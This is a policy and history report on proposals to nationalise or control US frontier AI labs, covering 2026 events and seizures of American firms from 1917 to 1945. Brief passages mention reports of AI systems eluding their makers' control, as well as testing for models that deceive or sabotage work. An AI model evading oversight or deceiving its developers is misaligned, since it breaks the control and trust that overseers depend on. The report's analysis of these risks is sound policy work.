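# Nationalising frontier AI labs for national security: precedents, legal routes and likely effects on safety

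## What it means for a state to take over an AI lab

Nationalisation is the transfer of a firm or its assets into state ownership, by purchase or by compulsion. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and arms makers. Since 2024 politicians, researchers and commentators have argued over whether the United States should nationalise its frontier labs, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters mostly cite national security. As of December 2026 no government owns a frontier lab outright, but the US government has gained some control over what the American labs release without buying shares in them.

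### Forms of state control

A state can control a firm in several ways, of which ownership is the most complete. In a seizure, the state takes possession of a firm and operates it for a time, while the owners keep legal title. A compulsion order requires a private firm to supply, prioritise or change something, but leaves the owners in control of the rest. A government shareholding is part-ownership, with or without voting rights. A golden share is a special kind of shareholding that lets a government veto specified company decisions, however small its stake. Regulation, the most familiar form of control, sets general rules for every firm of a certain kind.

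| Form | Who owns the firm | Who gives the orders | Who bears the losses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The state | Officials, or managers whom the state appoints | Taxpayers | Sale or closure, if at all |
| Seizure | The existing owners | Officials, often through the existing managers | Often disputed; owners may claim compensation | The state hands the firm back |
| Compulsion order | The existing owners | Managers, except on the matter in the order | Owners, though the state usually pays for goods it orders | The firm complies, the order lapses or a court strikes it down |
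| Government shareholding | The state and private investors | The board, with the state casting whatever votes its shares carry | All shareholders, up to what they invested | The state sells |
| Regulation | The existing owners | Managers, within the rules | Owners | Repeal or amendment |

A government can own part of a company without controlling it, for example by holding a tenth of its shares with no votes. It can also control a company without owning any of it. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The public lost access to them, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's ownership did not change, but the company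 could not sell its newest product. In the table's terms this was a compulsion order, although the government used a law written for exports. The more usual American instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise, direct and finance industrial production for national defence. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026.

Some proposals call for a centralised project, a single state-led programme that absorbs or replaces a country's competing labs. A government could create one through full nationalisation or through contracts and compulsion orders. The word "takeover" therefore means little unless it is clear which decisions pass to the state.

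### What there is to take

Very little of a frontier lab's value is fixed in one place, unlike that of a steel company, which is mostly in its furnaces and rolling mills. The lab's central asset is its model weights, the numbers set by training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The file is tiny for what it cost to make. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

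Running the model or training its successor takes compute (chips and data centres), and labs rent much of it. Anthropic depends heavily on data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, so a government that took over Anthropic would acquire rental agreements and have to deal with both companies. Google DeepMind can use its parent company's data centres, but it is a division of Alphabet and has no shares of its own that a state could buy. A government would have to separate it from Alphabet's other businesses, such as search.

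A lab also has staff and trade secrets, which overlap because knowledge of training methods, data preparation and failed approaches is partly in documents and partly in researchers' heads. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats protecting weights and protecting "algorithmic secrets" as separate problems. The distinction also applies to a takeover, because an official can carry off the weights on a drive, but not all of the secrets. Finally, a lab has contracts with customers and suppliers, and investors who cover the gap between its revenue and its payments to suppliers.

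Taking over an AI lab differs from taking over a steel mill because model weights can be copied. The state could take a copy and leave the lab with its own. Possession also would not give the state exclusive control, because another copy may be on a cloud provider's servers or held by a thief.

Staff can also leave, and California, where most of the labs are, does not enforce non-compete clauses. A government can order a company to do things, but it cannot in practice order a researcher to have good ideas. A lab depends more on its particular staff than a steel mill does, because the mill keeps its equipment when workers quit and a new crew can learn to run it.

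The third difference is how fast the assets lose value. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made this point in a Guardian article that InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises. Labs spend enormous sums on a model, a new version displaces it within months, and open models from Chinese developers, which anyone can download, may trail the American leaders by only a few months. Schneier and Sanders were writing about whether the labs can ever make money, and proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable. In a takeover on security grounds, the weights alone would give the state only a short lead. To keep it, the state must keep training new models, which requires the staff, the rented chips and a great deal of new money, since private investors are unlikely to fund a firm they no longer own.

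A model loses commercial value when a better one appears, but it keeps its abilities, so its weights are still worth guarding. For example, a model that can break into a badly defended network today can still do so next year if nobody has fixed the network's defences.

### The national-security grounds

Advocates of state control give four main reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

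The plainest national security ground for a takeover is theft by a rival state. If another government copies the weights, it gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes protection against "exploitation and theft by adversaries" federal policy. The second ground is misuse. Criminals, terrorists or hostile agencies might use a model to attack computer systems or develop a biological weapon. This worry prompted the order, which followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities.

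The third ground is military advantage. In a scenario Barnett and Scher call the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They drew it from writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The fourth is loss of control over the AI, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if AI much more capable than people arrives soon. Milder forms have already been reported. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control had led Trump to ask the labs for a voluntary safety pact.

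A state that fears theft wants locked buildings and vetted staff, while one that fears misuse wants a say over who gets access, which it can have through regulation. A government that takes over a lab both to gain military advantage and to prevent loss of control will at some point have to choose between going faster and going slower. Compared with light-touch regulation, Barnett and Scher expect a national project to cut the risk of misuse from high to low, but to raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian order from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour a third course, an international halt, and nobody has measured any of them. Still, it is plausible that central control helps most against outsiders getting hold of the model and least against dangers from the model itself or from whoever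 controls it.

### Four parts of safety

"Safety" has no fixed meaning in this debate. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), by Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan found that the framework's idea of safety covers only catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the development of AI. It leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Judging a change of owner also requires looking at what a lab does, or fails to do, about such dangers. A takeover could affect four of these activities in different directions.

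When most people think of AI safety, they think first of research and testing against dangerous model behaviour. Researchers check whether a model deceives its users, sabotages work or can help build a weapon, and they look for training methods that prevent this. Doing this well requires full access to the model and people who understand it. Khan observes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks model access, the newest methods and the developers' talent. Taking over a lab would give the government access at once, but how much talent it gained would depend on who stayed. Khan also points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, a scientific problem that ownership would not solve.

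States have long experience of guarding against theft with guarded rooms, access logs and background checks. These measures also limit testing, because outsiders who are denied access cannot examine the model.

A takeover also affects who can block decisions to train, release or pause a model, and who outside the lab can see the reasons for them. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. Khan notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. In both schemes the developer and the examiner are separate bodies. Nationalisation would put them under one owner, so scrutiny would have to come from elsewhere, such as Congress, the courts or the press.

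The last part is use restrictions, the limits that a developer sets, by contract or by training, on what others may do with its model. A government may want tight limits for the public but find that they obstruct its own use of the model as a customer. A state that owned the lab could exempt itself from them.

### Washington and the labs in December 2026

On paper, almost every tie between the US government and the frontier labs is voluntary. The main testing body is a small centre in the Department of Commerce, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to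 NIST's page on CAISSI, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing only the public version, with its safeguards intact, would reveal little about what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights.

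The centre is poorly equipped for the job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and attention.

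The June order, number 14409, added a second channel. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency, the main American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The threshold does not include biological misuse or loss of control. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licence requirement, and Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

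The administration finished the detailed framework in August but has not made it public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people at the briefings, that the framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and that during the review the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had access. Several officials, rather than one office, would conduct the review. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

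Observers still disagree about how voluntary any of this is. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls it a licensing system in all but name. Its best evidence is the timing. Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. A company that has just seen a competitor's product disappear from the market has an obvious reason to agree to requests, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected instead that the export controls followed no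 formal test or agreed threshold, so a lab could not know in advance what would trigger them.

Defence contracts also tie labs to the government. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic tried to negotiate its own terms for such work, which led to a legal fight that has run since February 2026. A contract makes the government a customer, which can refuse to buy but has no general right to direct what the lab trains or releases.

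Trump said in June that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported. The labs were still privately owned on 30 October, when the journalist Spencer Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

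## Proposals for a government takeover, and the alternatives, 2024–2026

Some researchers inside the labs wanted nationalisation before the idea reached Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that one of them took Jeremie Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, aside during a lab visit and urged him to recommend it to the US government. Harris, who was working on a report that came out in March 2024, thought the measure extreme. In June 2024, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, brought the idea into the mainstream.

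### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work. He said this was mainly a prediction rather than a recommendation. He expected officials to see a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, or to discover Chinese spies in the labs, and then conclude that a start-up should not be in charge of such a technology.

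Ownership matters little in Aschenbrenner's account. He thought literal nationalisation possible, but expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Once the initial danger had passed, companies could go back to civilian products, as Boeing did when it turned its bomber technology into the 707 airliner.

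His argument rested mainly on the risk of theft. He argued that a private company probably could not keep out China's intelligence services if they made stealing model weights their first priority. The defences would include constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave and guards at the data centres, and only a state can provide some of these. He also thought it absurd to leave a decisive weapon with a chief executive, or with a board like OpenAI's, which had tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023 and failed.

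The safety argument for a takeover depends on the size of the American lead. A country could stop for six months to check that it can control its systems if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. Private labs would have to agree among themselves to stop, and competition makes that hard.

His safeguards are thin by comparison. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress had known nothing of the Manhattan Project. Allies such as Britain and Japan would join and act as a check. Otherwise he relied on the courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders. He admitted that hardly anyone had worked out a chain of command, and that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

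Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it cannot be proved wrong yet, but its early steps have arrived roughly on time. He expected Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's Mythos provided the hacking demonstration in April 2026, and by June the National Security Agency was responsible for deciding which models count as dangerous. A White House accord has since encouraged labs to let outside evaluators work inside them, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

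The project itself has not appeared. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the labs still compete with each other and that Anthropic was preparing in September to sell shares on the stock market, which suggests the company did not expect to be absorbed into a state programme. Aschenbrenner's forecast can be read in more than one way, since he wrote that the national security state would get involved "in one form or another". On a loose reading that has already happened, but there is little sign of the merged labs and secure site that a stricter reading would require.

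*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay, disputes that it was a forecast. The reply argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely, because officials who believe the description will act on it. This objection is hard to test, but the essay did influence later proposals. Harris and Harris cite the essay as the work that made a national project a mainstream topic.

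### Control by degrees

The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied in August 2024 that the US government could achieve its aims without a single project. Under their alternative, which they called soft nationalisation, the government would add controls one at a time as its concerns grew and fully nationalise labs only as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including monitoring a lab's daily operations, vetting its customers, restricting its staff and buying its shares.

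Cheng and Katzke had practical reasons to doubt a merger. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and had tied their AI work so closely to their other products that a government could not easily separate it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was worth about $3 trillion. American politicians also tend to believe that private competition produces better technology, and would need to abandon that belief before supporting a merger. Above all, Cheng and Katzke thought that the government cares about particular uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons design, and can control those without owning the companies.

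These reasons are good in ordinary times but weaker in an emergency. Aschenbrenner compared such an emergency to March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it. A government that feared for the country's survival would probably not let Google's share price stop it. Cheng and Katzke allowed for this but expected officials to take several years to become so alarmed, which is not far from Aschenbrenner's timeline.

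Aschenbrenner never required state ownership, so the two sides are closer than they look. They disagree about whether the labs will merge. The record up to December 2026 fits gradual control better. The government has used testing agreements, early access to models and one sudden export restriction, and has left the companies separate. These measures could still lead to a merger.

### A race with public money

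Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, which is weaker support than a unanimous vote for that one proposal.

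The proposal combines a very large government purchase with compulsory orders to suppliers. Despite its name, the state would not take over anything. Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges a supplier to fill them before its other business.

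The commission justified its proposal on the ground of American leadership over China. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the country would have room to slow down, whereas the commission's proposal treats arriving first as the aim. Neither of the actions it lists would protect the weights from theft, test the systems or settle who would control them.

### Gladstone's secure project

Harris and Harris tried to fill those gaps. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special-forces soldiers, and published their findings in April 2025. Their central claim is that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. Insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. Harris and Harris also argue that the Chinese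 government could learn of a breakthrough at OpenAI before the US government did, because American agencies may not spy on American companies. On this view, the United States has no lead to protect until it secures the labs.

Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the published version has long passages blacked out. The public cases it cites are real: hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers obtained a key to Microsoft's cloud data. None of these was a theft of a frontier lab's weights. The only evidence on weight theft comes from the insiders, who may well be right.

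The former soldiers toured a working data centre and described an attack, costing $20,000 to $30,000, that would put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses are harder to fix because Chinese factories make many of the electrical parts, some of which have no other supplier. Several teams had studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to withstand attacks by a determined state, and provisionally concluded that they could not. If they are right, a government that took over today's labs would still have to build a new site to make the project secure.

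Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise the labs, hire them or only offer them incentives. If one department had to lead, they favour the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work day to day. The department would therefore supervise while private labs built the systems.

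The project would also have to keep private investors because of its cost. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of what Congress spends each year outside mandatory programmes such as Social Security. The plan offers investors profits from any model the project judges safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

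The chain of command is the most original part of the plan. The authors warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give a four-year political appointee more power than any leader in history. They look to the nuclear chain of command, which has to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. But people can ask an AI for almost anything, while the operator of a nuclear weapon chooses little more than where to aim and whether to launch, so the project would need to check the instructions people give to its most dangerous models. Researchers would have to report problems and would be protected as whistleblowers. Overseers would talk to them directly and could halt the work after a serious breach.

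Much of this takes the form of questions, such as how many people should have to approve a major decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes a more definite proposal, in which Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid the training of a new model, or any expansion of what the system is allowed to do. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. As Harris and Harris note of any such check, the board's veto would make secrecy harder to maintain, because every extra person with a say could leak information.

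### Whether rivals would allow it

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted on the point agreed that a national project of this size would use too much electricity to hide. China would know about it from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AI because no major power would let a rival openly pursue permanent dominance. It would begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and might end by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They wanted the United States to accept this standoff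 and make it stable, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete with China by ordinary means such as making more chips at home.

Harris and Harris accept most of the premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They think China is just as likely to sabotage the labs if they stay private, because it will respond to how close a lab is to superintelligence, whoever owns it. A private lab would face the attack without a state to defend it. They want the project to include offensive operations against Chinese AI from its first day, and admit this could lead to escalation.

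If rivals respond only to capability, a takeover makes little difference to the danger and may improve the defences. But governments usually pay attention to each other's stated aims too, so a state project that announces a race would probably be about the most provocative form AI development could take, and attacks on Chinese labs would add to the provocation. The warning therefore applies more to the commission's version than to a government that quietly guards its labs. Sabotage might also fail, because the attacker has to know how close the other side is, and destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere.

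### The case for public ownership

Other advocates of a takeover care less about China than about who profits from AI and who decides how people use it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail commercially. It would split each company, moving the researchers and product engineers to national laboratories under congressional oversight and turning the data centres into local or regional utilities, like water or power companies. Under public control, the models would be open, use properly licensed training data and not promote brands for payment. The new agencies would stop pursuing AGI and limit training runs according to cost and public benefit.

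Executives and investors would receive no generous exit, and researchers would go onto civil-service pay. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave for whatever private labs remained. This may be the hardest part of the plan to carry out, because so much of a lab's value is in its staff, and they could move to Google, which the plan leaves in business. The commercial failure may also never come. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to list their shares in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, and Karpf notes that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. If one of them did collapse, its weights would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, so a government worried about security might want to be the buyer anyway.

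Spencer Ackerman would nationalise the companies without waiting for a collapse. Many readers took his October column calling for nationalisation as a proposal for a bailout, and one pointed to the large sums France paid owners when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He regards the companies as holders of a weapon of mass destruction, which makes their control of it a question of sovereignty, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act to take them over. The Fifth Amendment is an obstacle because it requires just compensation for a taking. The proposal also has a political difficulty, because Ackerman objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and a federal takeover would give their models to the government that runs it.

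In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a more cautious case for nationalising only parts of the industry. They argued that AI can do great good or enormous harm, much like nuclear technology, which states control tightly. They also argued that a few companies are gaining political power from AI, and that the public paid for much of the early research and supplied the training data. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their case and then answers it.

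Khanna replies that a state can fence off uranium and inspect the sites that process it, while AI is code and knowledge that have already spread across borders. Freely downloadable Chinese models run on ordinary laptops. His point is fair for AI in general but weaker for the newest models, whose weights a few companies still keep private. Khanna grants that the nuclear comparison holds best for these models. He still expects state-owned labs to build slower and less capable AI, though perhaps safer, and he would prefer the state to act as referee.

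Adam Thierer goes further and rejects every form of state ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the company outright, from "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings or profit-sharing. (Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalisation" more broadly, for any gradual increase in government control.) By then, soft nationalisation in Thierer's sense had supporters in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies, and officials in the Trump administration had reportedly discussed taking stakes.

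Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work. Competing firms find out by trying them, and the failures cost their investors money. A government that owns AI companies has to choose which firms, methods and uses to support, and it will tend to do so for political reasons. He also sees state ownership of a technology people use to communicate as a threat to free speech. Where AI causes problems, he would rely on broad taxes and on rules that apply to everyone.

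This argument has some force against Schneier and Sanders, because they want public officials to choose the direction of research. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who shares Thierer's general view of government but made an exception for this technology. Competition may lead to better models, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. With only about five companies at the frontier, there is also less experimentation to lose than in most industries, although that experimentation has produced very rapid progress.

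### Leaving the labs private

The labs themselves have proposed giving the government more power without changing who owns them. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would base a federal law on rules that California, New York and Illinois had already adopted. Large developers would have to protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff, report serious incidents and pay for an independent audit every year. Employees who raised concerns would have legal protection. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Federal agencies could not use a frontier model on government systems until it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

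Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the testing requirement is only as strong as the federal testing centre's capacity to keep up, because the centre could neither block a release nor delay one past its deadline. The centre is small, so this is a serious weakness. She also questions OpenAI's plan to create a private industry of assessors, since with about five labs to examine, government staff might be quicker and more independent.

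Anthropic asked for tougher rules eight days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026), and state laws would stand until Congress passed something at least as strict. Ackerman attacked a draft bill that would let the government block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He read this as permission to cause anything less. His reading is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal, but such a law would leave a lot to the companies' judgement.

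Amodei's outline of November 2026 has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. Under the speed limits, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could also block a training run that it judged too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as impractical and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The plan would give the government almost as much control over training as Aschenbrenner wanted, but the labs would keep their owners and remain separate competitors.

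Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Responding to an earlier version in September, Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but asked why the head of the winning company should write the rules. Limiting the speed of every company can protect the one in the lead. The objection concerns Amodei's motives and influence more than the measures, which Congress could adopt in a form he did not choose.

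These plans would protect less against theft than a takeover would. OpenAI's plan would make security a legal duty and Anthropic's would attach fines to it, but each lab would still be responsible for keeping foreign states out. If Aschenbrenner is right that no company can do that alone, the government would have to help guard the labs, with vetted staff and protected buildings, even if they stayed privately owned.

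## American seizures of working firms, 1917–1952

Between 1917 and 1952 the American government took over railways, coal mines, arms factories and a chain of shops. Most takeovers were temporary seizures rather than nationalisations. They are the closest American precedents for taking control of a working AI lab against its owners' wishes. They also led to the Supreme Court ruling that still limits what a president can seize without authorisation from Congress.

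### How a seizure worked

A seizure began with an executive order. The president declared that trouble at a named firm threatened the war effort, cited his legal authority and told a cabinet secretary to take possession. The secretary then sent a representative, often an army officer, to the plant. The firm's managers usually stayed and ran it for the government. When the government took the coal mines in 1943, it told the owners to fly the American flag at the pits and put up signs reading "United States Property".

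Little else had to change. In one wartime order, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to keep the terms of employment that were in force on the day of the takeover, unless the labour board changed them. Truman's 1952 order seizing most of the country's steel mills let managers keep collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends unless the Secretary of Commerce objected. The Secretary had to return each plant once defence no longer required him to hold it and he had reason to believe it would run effectively afterwards.

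Justice Felix Frankfurter compiled a list of seizures for the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on the steel mills. It has 50 entries for labour disputes between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945, and eight for other wartime causes. Some entries cover one factory and others a whole industry, so the number of firms seized was much larger. Labour disputes account for most of the entries because the National War Labor Board, which settled them, had no power to enforce its decisions. If a company or a union defied the board, the president could seize the plant and have officials impose the board's terms.

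The other eight had mostly done poor or late work. A Remington Rand plant made substandard parts for the Norden bombsight, and a Los Angeles shipyard cost too much and fell behind schedule. Lord Manufacturing refused to sell to the Navy at the price the Navy had set. The government did not seize any of the eight to acquire technology it lacked, which is one of the aims of the AI proposals.

Some of the seized plants had little to do with the war. In November 1943 the Army took over tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that were processing leather for handbags. Fairchild and Grossman's official Army history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959), quotes an Army labour specialist who admitted that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The War Department had asked not to be involved, but the government seized the tanneries to show that nobody could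 defy the board.

Seizure usually got people back to work quickly, but changing the management was harder. Air Associates, a New Jersey aircraft-parts firm with Army contracts worth about $1.4 million, refused to deal with the union its workers had elected, and strikes delayed its deliveries. Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 30 October 1941, and an Air Forces colonel took possession the next morning. Production soon returned to normal. At the War Department's urging, the board replaced the managers, and the company signed a union contract on 26 December. The Army left three days later. Within three months the firm was behind schedule again. It improved only after the old managers, who apparently knew how to run the factory, regained control in April 1942.

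In August 1942 the Army seized S. A. Woods, a Boston shell-maker. The president and vice-president owned a controlling interest and would not co-operate, so the Army hired the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run the plants. Murray ran them for three years, longer than the Army needed the shells. The Army could buy shells more cheaply elsewhere, but Woods also made scarce woodworking machines, and Murray did not want to make those without the more profitable shell orders.

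One engineering firm could take over another's shell factory because the work was similar and the machines stayed in place. Only a handful of companies could run a frontier lab, and all of them are its competitors. A government that lost the lab's managers would have to bring in a competitor or try to run the lab itself.

### The railways, 1917–1920

The largest American seizure was of the railways. In the first winter after the United States entered the First World War, freight bound for the Atlantic ports congested the eastern lines, and on 28 December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took possession of most of the country's railways. He used a 1916 law that allowed the president to take over transport systems in wartime, and appointed his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, as Director General of Railroads.

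McAdoo at first left the railway presidents in charge of operations. In May 1918 he replaced them with federal managers, who answered to the government instead of the shareholders. Most of these managers came from the companies' own staff.

Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, each railroad company received a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to 30 June 1917. This protected owners from losses while the government was in charge, and probably made them more willing to accept the takeover. The formula suited a mature industry with steady earnings. An AI lab that loses money while its market value rises rapidly would get little or nothing from it, and its investors would object.

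Under McAdoo the railways shared freight cars, sent goods by the most direct route and cut competing passenger services. Congestion eased during 1918. He also raised wages sharply and put up freight rates by about a quarter, but costs grew faster than revenue, and federal control cost taxpayers more than $1 billion. Much of that came from wartime inflation and from keeping rates down, so it does not prove that officials ran the trains badly. Government engineers drew up standard designs for locomotives and freight cars, some of which railways went on copying for years afterwards, but the technology was already well understood.

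After the war, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control of the railways for five years, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the lines to their owners on 1 March 1920, 16 months after the armistice.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

Montgomery Ward sold household goods by post and through 600 shops. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) puts its workforce at 78,000 and its customers at 30 million. American farmers bought one-fifth of their manufactured goods from the company. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1942 he accepted a union contract at his Chicago warehouse only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. When the contract expired he refused to renew it, and in April 1944 the workers went on strike.

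It was not clear that Roosevelt had statutory authority to seize a retailer. The War Labor Disputes Act, usually called the Smith–Connally Act, had passed in June 1943 and let the president seize any plant, mine or facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of things that the war effort required or could use. Montgomery Ward's lawyers said the act did not cover the company because it mainly distributed civilian goods.

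The Attorney General, Francis Biddle, answered that farming depended on Montgomery Ward's supplies, that one of its divisions made aircraft parts, and that the strike might spread. He also pointed out that the company had repeatedly called itself essential to the war when it wanted scarce materials, and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings on that basis. This made it awkward for Avery to deny that the company was essential. AI labs that tell Washington they are vital to national security to get electricity, chips or contracts are giving a future Attorney General similar evidence.

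Biddle then argued, much more broadly, that even without the statute, the president's constitutional powers in wartime let him act against labour disputes that could seriously disrupt the war effort.

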